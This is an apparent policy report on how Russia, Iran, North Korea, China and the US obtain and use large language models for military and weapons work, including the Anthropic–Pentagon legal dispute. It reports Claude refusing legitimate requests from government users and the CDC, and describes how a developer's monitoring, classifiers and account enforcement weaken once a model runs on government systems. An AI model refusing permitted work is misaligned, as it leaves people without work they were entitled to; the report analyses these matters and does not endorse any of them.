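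Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's models largely began as Qwen, which Alibaba develops, so models based on Alibaba's weights probably processed most of the platform's tokens.

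A Russian law passed in July 2026 distinguishes "sovereign" models, which a Russian company developed entirely and controls at every stage, from "national" models, which include foreign open-source parts. GigaChat could qualify as sovereign, while the Qwen-based models could only be national. The distinction may matter to a weapons institute, because a presidential decree of March 2022 bans operators of critical infrastructure, including nuclear and defense organisations, from buying foreign software. Rules on domestic software long made an exception for open-source code, but the government is ending that exception. An institute that has to satisfy its own security officers might therefore choose GigaChat even if its scientists would prefer Kimi.

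### Russia's chips, electricity and specialists

The United States has barred Russia from buying Nvidia's AI chips since 2022, so Russian companies have relied on middlemen. bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta, reports that these grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen in 2026. Training Sber's GigaChat 4 in 60 days would take about 300 servers with eight H100s each. One year of imports at the 2024 level would have been more than enough, and Sber probably trained the model mostly on hardware it already owned.

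Supply limits Russian buyers more than money does. Together they have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, less than half a percent of what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026. But at an ordinary price of $300,000 per server, even the lower figure would pay for 5,000 servers, far more than Russian buyers can find.

Russia has no factory that could make up for its shortage of chips. Its Elbrus and Baikal processors were made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. More than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal chips stayed in Taiwan. The Russia Program reports that the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong won't take over production because they fear US sanctions. Baikal's first AI chips should appear around 2029 or 2030, and the planned designs already lag behind Nvidia's.

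The remaining option is to buy finished Chinese chips. During President Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref said that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on them, Reuters reported. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the same Huawei chip, the Ascend 950, and Russian customers may have to wait years. Beijing could hold Russia back without banning these sales, simply by letting its own companies buy first.

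Electricity also limits growth. bne IntelliNews puts the total capacity of Russia's data centers at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as one xAI campus near Memphis. The Russia Program gives 2.6 gigawatts for 2024, presumably because it counts differently. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new sites. However, a cluster that could train another GigaChat 4 would need about 5 megawatts, so the shortage is an obstacle only to a much larger successor.

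RFE/RL (2025) describes an exodus of technical talent from Russia and political pressure on those who stay. Former president Dmitry Medvedev called the creator of Yandex's assistant "a terrible coward" after the assistant avoided a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Russia's research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and dismisses GigaChat as a niche product. Judging by GigaChat 4, Sber seems to have kept enough good engineers for one serious project, but Russia may not have enough for several.

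### Do Russian weapons institutes use these models?

There is no public evidence that a Russian biological, chemical or nuclear weapons institute uses GigaChat or any other Russian model. Euronext's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* reports that in mid-2026 Putin said Russia was one of only three countries able to develop homegrown models for sensitive work such as defense. His claim describes an ambition more than a working system. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, ordered an AI assistant to search media reports and closed databases together, but the contractor never delivered one that worked, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026), which draws on leaked documents.

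However, an institute could run GigaChat 4 on two servers without telling anyone, even Sber. The few dozen servers that still reached Russia in 2026 would be enough for several institutes.

Russia has one model trained from scratch, Sber's GigaChat, and many adapted from Chinese models. If new Chinese weights became unavailable, a Russian program could keep working with GigaChat and would mainly lose quality on the hardest questions. Russia depends on China less for weights than for the chips Sber will need to train and run GigaChat's successors.

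### Iran's national AI platform

Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, called for a push into AI in 2021, and the government drew up a centralised strategy to reduce dependence on foreigners. Recorded Future (2026), a US threat intelligence company, says that sanctions and isolation have severely limited its results.

Iran's main project is a national AI platform, on which Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is a leading partner. Officials showed Khamenei a demonstration in January 2025 and unveiled a prototype that March. They announced the platform again in August, according to TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security* (2025). The full launch was due in March 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran Unveils Prototype of National AI Platform*. No outside account confirms that it happened, and by early April the country was at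 war.

The developers of Iran's prototype AI platform say it includes language models, models that handle images as well as text, and software agents. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* reports that it uses open-source technology and runs on domestic servers. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the institute behind it, said it used no foreign API and would keep running if Iran lost its internet connection. That design suits a country that has to expect sanctions and internet shutdowns, but it is little evidence of the models' quality. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the models, or even their names and sizes.

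"Open-source" here probably means adapting a foreign model to Persian, as smaller Iranian projects have done. In 2024 researchers at the University of Tehran released PersianMind, which they made by adding Persian vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and training it further on about 2 billion tokens of Persian text, a ten-thousandth of what Sber planned to use for GigaChat 4. An Iranian company, Part, built its Dorna model on Llama 3 in much the same way. This kind of work improves a model's Persian but adds little scientific knowledge, and a weapons scientist who reads English could use the original model or a newer one instead.

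Iran has not published how many AI chips it has. CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an official Iranian page, says a national "GPU farm" (a shared cluster of AI chips) is ready. In Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, says the government has bought the equipment but hasn't yet brought all the chips online. He doesn't say how many chips there are or who supplied them. Iran has bought restricted electronics through trading companies in other countries for decades, so it probably has some modern chips. A cluster large enough to train a model like GigaChat 4 would be harder to assemble unnoticed, and no known Iranian model suggests that Iran has one.

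### War damage, blackouts and isolation

On April 6, 2026, a US-Israeli strike damaged laboratories at Sharif University and hit the data center that supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* calls the data center the platform's main hub and says it served thousands of systems and research projects. If so, the platform was more than a demonstration, though Iranian outlets had reason to stress the civilian loss. It is unclear whether Iran has since restored the data center. A rebuilt one might be bombed again, since President Trump threatened in late November to resume bombing after the New Year.

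Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure that the army and the Revolutionary Guards used inside universities. Iran International, an outlet critical of the government, reports that Sharif University works closely with the Ministry of Defense and the Revolutionary Guards, and that the EU, Britain and Japan have sanctioned it over military and missile projects. So the builders of Iran's main civilian AI system belong to an institution that also does weapons research. Sber has no publicly known link of this kind.

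Even so, there is no public evidence that the platform served a nuclear, chemical or biological program. Recorded Future describes Iranian use of AI in drones, missiles, naval operations and surveillance. These uses mostly involve specialised systems for tasks such as recognising a target or a face, which don't require a large language model.

Power cuts have made computing harder in Iran. In 2025 shortages led to rolling blackouts, and the authorities closed offices to save electricity. A large training cluster needs megawatts without interruption, which Iran's grid would struggle to supply. But the 16 chips that can run a model like Kimi K3 need only about 30 kilowatts including cooling, which a small diesel generator can supply. A small server room is also a far less obvious target than a national data center. War and blackouts therefore make it much harder for Iran to train a model than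 to run one.

Iran trains good engineers, but many graduates of Sharif and similar universities leave for better-paid work abroad. Those who stay have few foreign partners. Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said after the strike that no country had been willing to give Iran AI know-how, so all the research was done at home (Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*). Officials had earlier promised that researchers from two unnamed foreign countries would work on the platform, but it seems they either never came or contributed little.

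On this evidence, Iran's domestic AI consists of adapted foreign models running on Iranian servers. The models whose origins are known are American, and Iran could replace them with Chinese ones within hours. Iran depends on foreign developers continuing to publish models, though not on any single Chinese company.

### North Korea's research and its study of foreign AI

North Korea's AI work takes place in universities and state institutes. The government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and later merged it into the Ministry of Information Industry, according to DailyAI. The most visible group today is the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang. In June 2025 the university's website said the institute aimed to use GPT technology, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, "to even replace people's intellectual labor", according to Asia Business Daily's *North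 Korea Ventures into AI*. North Korea has not shown such a model, so outsiders cannot test one.

North Korean researchers published only 161 papers on AI from 2017 to 2023, according to figures in Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. Chinese researchers published about 860,000. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that the count leaves out domestic journals and that publications are a poor measure of skill. Both objections are fair, especially since North Korea's hackers are much better than its publication record would suggest. But even skilled researchers need thousands of chips to train a large model.

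Some of North Korea's AI research has obvious military or nuclear relevance. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim 2024) describes machine learning for wargames and nuclear reactor safety. This kind of machine learning uses small, single-task models that a few researchers can train on ordinary computers. Kim Il Sung University also trains nuclear scientists, and NTI's *Kim Il Sung University* lists it as a nuclear research site. An AI institute on the same campus could easily help these scientists, but no published source shows that it has.

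In May 2026, North Korean state media reported a test of a cruise missile with AI guidance, according to The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026). Even if the claim is true, guidance software that matches camera images to a target has almost nothing in common with a model that answers a chemist's questions.

North Korean researchers have studied American models closely. In February 2025 the propaganda outlet Voice of Korea showed members of the institute with material on ChatGPT, including a document titled "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US*. The Korea Times concluded that North Korea was apparently using ChatGPT in its AI studies. The pictures don't prove this, because someone could have printed the document abroad. North Korean hackers' use of Gemini is much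 better evidence that parts of the state have working access to foreign models.

### Getting chips and training into North Korea

UN sanctions ban the supply of machinery and electronics, including computers, to North Korea and restrict scientific cooperation. It has been harder to know how well the sanctions work since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had documented violations for 15 years. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement, but it has no UN mandate.

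Outsiders know almost nothing about North Korea's AI hardware. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported in 2025 that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia gaming card, which can run a small language model but not a frontier one. North Korea could afford better hardware, since its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Two AI servers would cost a tiny fraction of that, and smugglers already bring much bulkier goods across the Chinese border. A few such servers could well be in the country already without outsiders knowing.

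North Korea's isolation affects its people more than its equipment. Very few North Koreans are allowed to use the internet, so most programmers can't follow a field that changes every month. To compensate, the government sends a trusted few abroad. Kim Kwang Hyok, director of the university's AI institute, said in 2025 that it was sending students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia, and called sanctions a significant obstacle, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). Other researchers have written papers with colleagues abroad, including in China. Through these contacts, North Koreans can learn to install and retrain an open-weight model, which may be the most useful skill they could bring home.

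Any domestic large language model in North Korea is most likely a local copy of a foreign one, perhaps with some retraining in Korean. This is inferred from what the country lacks, and no public evidence shows a copy running in a weapons institute. North Korea would not need China's permission to get a copy as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights. It relies on China much more for hardware, since most smuggled electronics would have to come across the Chinese border or through Chinese traders.

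### What the three can get from one another

Of the three countries, Russia has the most to offer the others. It already trains North Korean researchers, and has helped modernize North Korean arms factories since the two countries signed a defense treaty in 2024, according to RUSI, a British defense institute. Recorded Future thinks AI from Russian drones could reach Iran by a similar route, and lists the Russian face recognition program FindFace among the tools of Iran's security services. These examples all concern conventional weapons and policing. There is no public sign that Russia has given either country AI for biological, chemical or nuclear work.

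Sber has since published GigaChat 4, which makes a formal transfer unnecessary for language models. It also published a 37-billion-parameter version for users with little hardware, which fits on a single H100. The smaller version's license allows only noncommercial use by individuals, but that is unlikely to stop a weapons program.

GigaChat currently adds little to what Iran and North Korea can download elsewhere, since several Chinese models and probably Amazon's Ergo are better. Its value to them is as a fallback if Beijing and American developers both stop publishing models. Moscow could still decide for itself whether to keep releasing GigaChat, and it has fewer reasons than either to withhold a model from Iran or North Korea. How useful GigaChat would be as a fallback in 2028 depends largely on whether Sber gets its Chinese chips.

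## How do states draw on the AI companies in their own territory?

The United States and China both buy most of their military AI from private companies. Both governments also have laws they could use to force a company to help, but neither is publicly known to have used them to get a language model for weapons work. The US nuclear weapons laboratories run OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer. This arrangement is openly acknowledged, and it is the clearest example of weapons institutions using a commercial frontier model.

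A government can get a domestic company's help by five means, and often combines them:

| Means | United States | China | What an unwilling company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Pentagon contracts with four AI developers | Army tenders for systems built on DeepSeek | Not bid, or refuse the terms |
| State ownership | Rare among AI developers | Small stakes with special rights, state investment funds | Very little |
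| Partnership | Shared research, tests of models before release | Joint projects with universities and companies | Withdraw |
| Political pressure | Threats to blacklist Anthropic | Pressure on DeepSeek to use Chinese chips | Go public or sue in the United States; delay in China |
| Legal compulsion | Defense Production Act, threatened against Anthropic | Intelligence, security and mobilisation laws | Sue in the United States; delay in China |

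Governments have a practical reason to buy from AI companies rather than compel them. A government can force a company to hand over a copy of its model, but it can hardly force the engineers to do their best work on the next one. Pressure has the same weakness. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia chips after the attempt failed.

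State ownership makes only a limited difference to how states draw on AI companies. Chinese state bodies hold stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with special rights that seem to be mainly for controlling online content. DeepSeek has no known state owner, yet Chinese military buyers ask for its models by name. Russia's Sber is state-controlled, but no public evidence links its models to weapons institutes.

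Partnering with AI companies can give a government access to models that it would struggle to get by law. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the US government's voluntary program for testing new models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

### What Chinese law requires

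Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), in a rough English translation, obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about that work. According to the legal website China Justice Observer, a separate provision lets an intelligence agency demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from a particular company or person.

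China's National Security Law of 2015 also requires citizens and organisations to help the security services, the police and "relevant military organs", according to a summary by China Justice Observer. The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires citizens and organisations to support counter-espionage work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency.

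The National Security Law may matter more to a weapons program than the better-known intelligence law. A weapons institute might count as a military organ, but it is not an intelligence agency, and designing a weapon is not intelligence work. None of these provisions specifies whether a company would have to retrain a model or remove its safeguards for such an institute.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. American officials often treat the obligation in Article 7 as unlimited. In 2018 lawyers for Huawei argued that it has limits, because cooperation must be "in accordance with the law" and the next article requires the agencies to protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that such limits mean little when a company has no independent court to enforce them.

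Some analysts think China's 2017 National Intelligence Law changed less than the debate about it suggests. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* notes that earlier laws, especially the counter-espionage law, had already granted similar powers. If so, Chinese companies faced much the same demands before 2017 and would still face them if Beijing repealed Article 7.

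Clarke's point matters more for a weapons program. A company that lost an argument with a security agency would have nowhere to appeal, even though the text does not create an unlimited duty. A company can sometimes delay, however. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba's affiliate Ant and its rival Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Ant began sharing such data in 2021, after regulators stopped its share sale and forced it to restructure. A weapons institute with support from the leadership could presumably apply similar pressure, and would have less reason to make the dispute public.

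### How military-civil fusion works

Much of China's military-civil fusion is ordinary contracting. A unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) writes a tender and often publishes it on a military procurement website. Companies, universities and state-owned defense groups bid. Bidders on secret projects need a security clearance. The winner may adapt an existing open-weight model to the unit's data and install it on the unit's own servers, which it can do without the company that trained the model.

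Many of the organisations that win AI-related contracts from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) are private. In a study of 338 such organisations by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Private companies also won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military systems. One of the biggest winners is a private firm from the inland city of Taiyuan that has clearance for classified work. Because companies compete for these contracts, the PLA seldom needs to force anyone to supply it.

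These contracts are a small part of what the army buys. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese business, searched more than 850,000 military procurement records for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". It found 1,617 tenders, or about one in 525 records. A keyword search is a crude measure because it can include "smart" equipment that contains little AI and miss AI tenders that use other words.

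*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 concerning command, communications, hacking, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The requests cover drone swarms, underwater vehicles and tools for making deepfakes, according to The Decoder's account. The PLA seems to prefer quick, cheap experiments to waiting for a breakthrough. It also wants software that helps officers make decisions, partly because few of them have been in combat.

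A tender shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it got. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products existed (Taipei Times, 2025). The same records show that the Chinese army and its affiliates still use Nvidia chips and look for more, including restricted ones. CSET researchers conclude from thousands of procurement documents that access to American computing power would help the army develop military AI (Emerging Technology Observatory, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*).

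### What the army does with DeepSeek

Procurement notices that mention DeepSeek increased during 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that military experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command. They also found that some powerful institutions in the army back the model while others doubt its usefulness. According to Taiwan News, Reuters had counted about a dozen tenders by late October that year in which PLA-affiliated organisations named DeepSeek. The projects Reuters described include robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets.

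The US government has made larger claims. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that procurement records for the army and the defense industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, but did not publish the evidence. This figure and Reuters' count of a dozen could both be right if many records mention the model only in passing, or if the official searched a wider set of records.

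DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about the official's claims. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, but this denial did not cover help for the army.

The tenders are good evidence that military buyers want DeepSeek's models. They are weak evidence that the company helps those buyers, because the army can use the weights without the company's involvement, as army researchers did with Meta's Llama. The US official said that DeepSeek's support went beyond open access to its models and included services to military research institutions. Contracts or staff records could confirm this, but none are public.

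All of these uses are conventional. There appears to be no public tender for a language model to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though a secret program would be unlikely to advertise one. A weapons laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's cooperation. China's legal powers over its AI companies would therefore matter more if those companies stopped publishing their best models, or if a program needed their engineers.

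### Commercial models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. In January 2025 Los Alamos announced an agreement to install OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos said then that staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications.

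By August 28, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, for researchers at all three laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* connects the work to the nuclear stockpile and reports that Venado was being used to help study how plutonium ages. The laboratories need this research to judge whether old warheads still work, and since 1992 they have relied mainly on simulations and smaller experiments instead of nuclear explosions.

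This arrangement lets the laboratories use a closed model without sending their questions over the internet, but with some delay in getting new models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. Each new model needs security approval and installation, so even a laboratory with a willing frontier developer can end up months behind the company's ordinary customers.

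OpenAI presents the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. It promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. It has not published which uses it has approved or rejected. Reviewing use cases also differs from monitoring, since a scientist may ask the model things that nobody listed in advance.

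Other companies besides OpenAI also supply the US government. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude would be available to about 10,000 people at Lawrence Livermore. That December the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. NNSA (2026) later announced an Amazon cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. The cloud will connect the agency's laboratories and factories and support its part of the Genesis Mission, but the announcement doesn't name any AI model.

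These agreements cover far more than weapons. Livermore, for example, also does energy, climate and biological research, so a license for its staff doesn't show that a warhead designer uses Claude. The Venado case is stronger evidence of weapons work because the machine is on a classified network and is used for work that includes the stockpile.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the ministry and several public bodies access to models from the French company Mistral. One of those bodies is the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs France's warheads. There is no public evidence that the division uses Mistral's models for warhead design. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment does not appear to have announced a comparable agreement.

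### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The contracts commit the companies to building prototypes that "improve military advantage" and provide for them to exchange information with the Pentagon.

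The dispute with Anthropic began that autumn, when the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to the Pentagon's request.

Hegseth made two threats that are hard to reconcile. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, and also to declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to serve the military without the restrictions.

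The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. Under the act's regulations, a company can reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model, with two clauses removed from the contract. An order to train a new model for weapons design would be harder for the government to defend, because the company doesn't supply one. An order to help develop biological weapons would require the company to commit a federal crime.

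The government chose to exclude Anthropic. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. These steps are further evidence that the agency was using Claude, although the public record does not show for what.

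Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with similar wording:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might sabotage the system | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, 2 to 1 |
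| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism, and Anthropic did not meet the definition | Restrictions built into Claude could stop it from working as the military intended |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Rita Lin noted that, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

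In the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not to punish its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

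On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

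For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Contractors can use Claude for other work, as MeriTalk explained after an earlier ruling, and other agencies can use it too. The nuclear weapons laboratories are under the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's designation does not bind them directly.

The appeals court listed Claude's block on making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as an example of the restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, although nobody in this dispute had asked Claude to help with such weapons. If the ruling stands, a company that trains its model to refuse any kind of military task gives the Pentagon an argument for excluding it. That could discourage developers from putting strong refusals into the versions they sell to governments.

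### What a company can achieve by refusing

A company that refuses a government can withhold its next model and its engineers' help, but it generally can't take back a model it has already installed. The California court found that once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not access it, change it, shut it down or see the prompts.

A company's refusal is not very effective if other companies will sell to the state. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a program to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and other companies took over the work. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

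Fighting the government can cost a company a great deal of money. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller developer might not survive such a fight, or might give in before anyone outside the company heard about it.

Anthropic's refusal made the government's demand public and brought it before two courts. But in a secret weapons program, the government could classify the request itself, so the company might be unable to tell the public what it had refused. And if every American developer refused, the laboratories could still run an open-weight model, though they would lose a few months of progress and the help of the people who built the model.

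### What safeguards mean when the state is the customer

An AI company's safeguards assume that the company can watch a customer and close its account. With a government, it often gives up both powers. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The District Court for the Northern District of California described how it differs from the commercial product:

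| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful tasks | Also shapes behavior, in models made for national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis |
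| Enforcement | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic relies on the contract |

Once a model is deployed, its training is the only safeguard that still acts on each request. The Pentagon and cloud companies test a model before they approve it, so they can learn what it refuses and ask for a different version. Anthropic can decline to make one, but it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy after deployment.

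Some exemptions for government users are reasonable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. A classifier like that would probably flag much of the legitimate work of a weapons laboratory's own staff.

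But a government can use the same exemption for an illegal program. The people running a biological weapons project might describe it as defensive, as Biopreparat did, and a developer that can't see the prompts would have to trust the description. The developer could ask for an independent inspector inside the government to review the logs, but no AI company is publicly known to have such an arrangement for biological work.

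That leaves the company's employees. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. Employees can protest publicly like this only if they know what the government wants. On a secret project, only a few people with clearances would know, and they could go to prison for telling a newspaper. An American contractor's employee can report suspected lawbreaking to an inspector general or to Congress, though protection against retaliation is weaker in intelligence work. Chinese law also lets people report official misconduct, but the report would go to another part of the same state, and the intelligence law requires them to keep the work secret.
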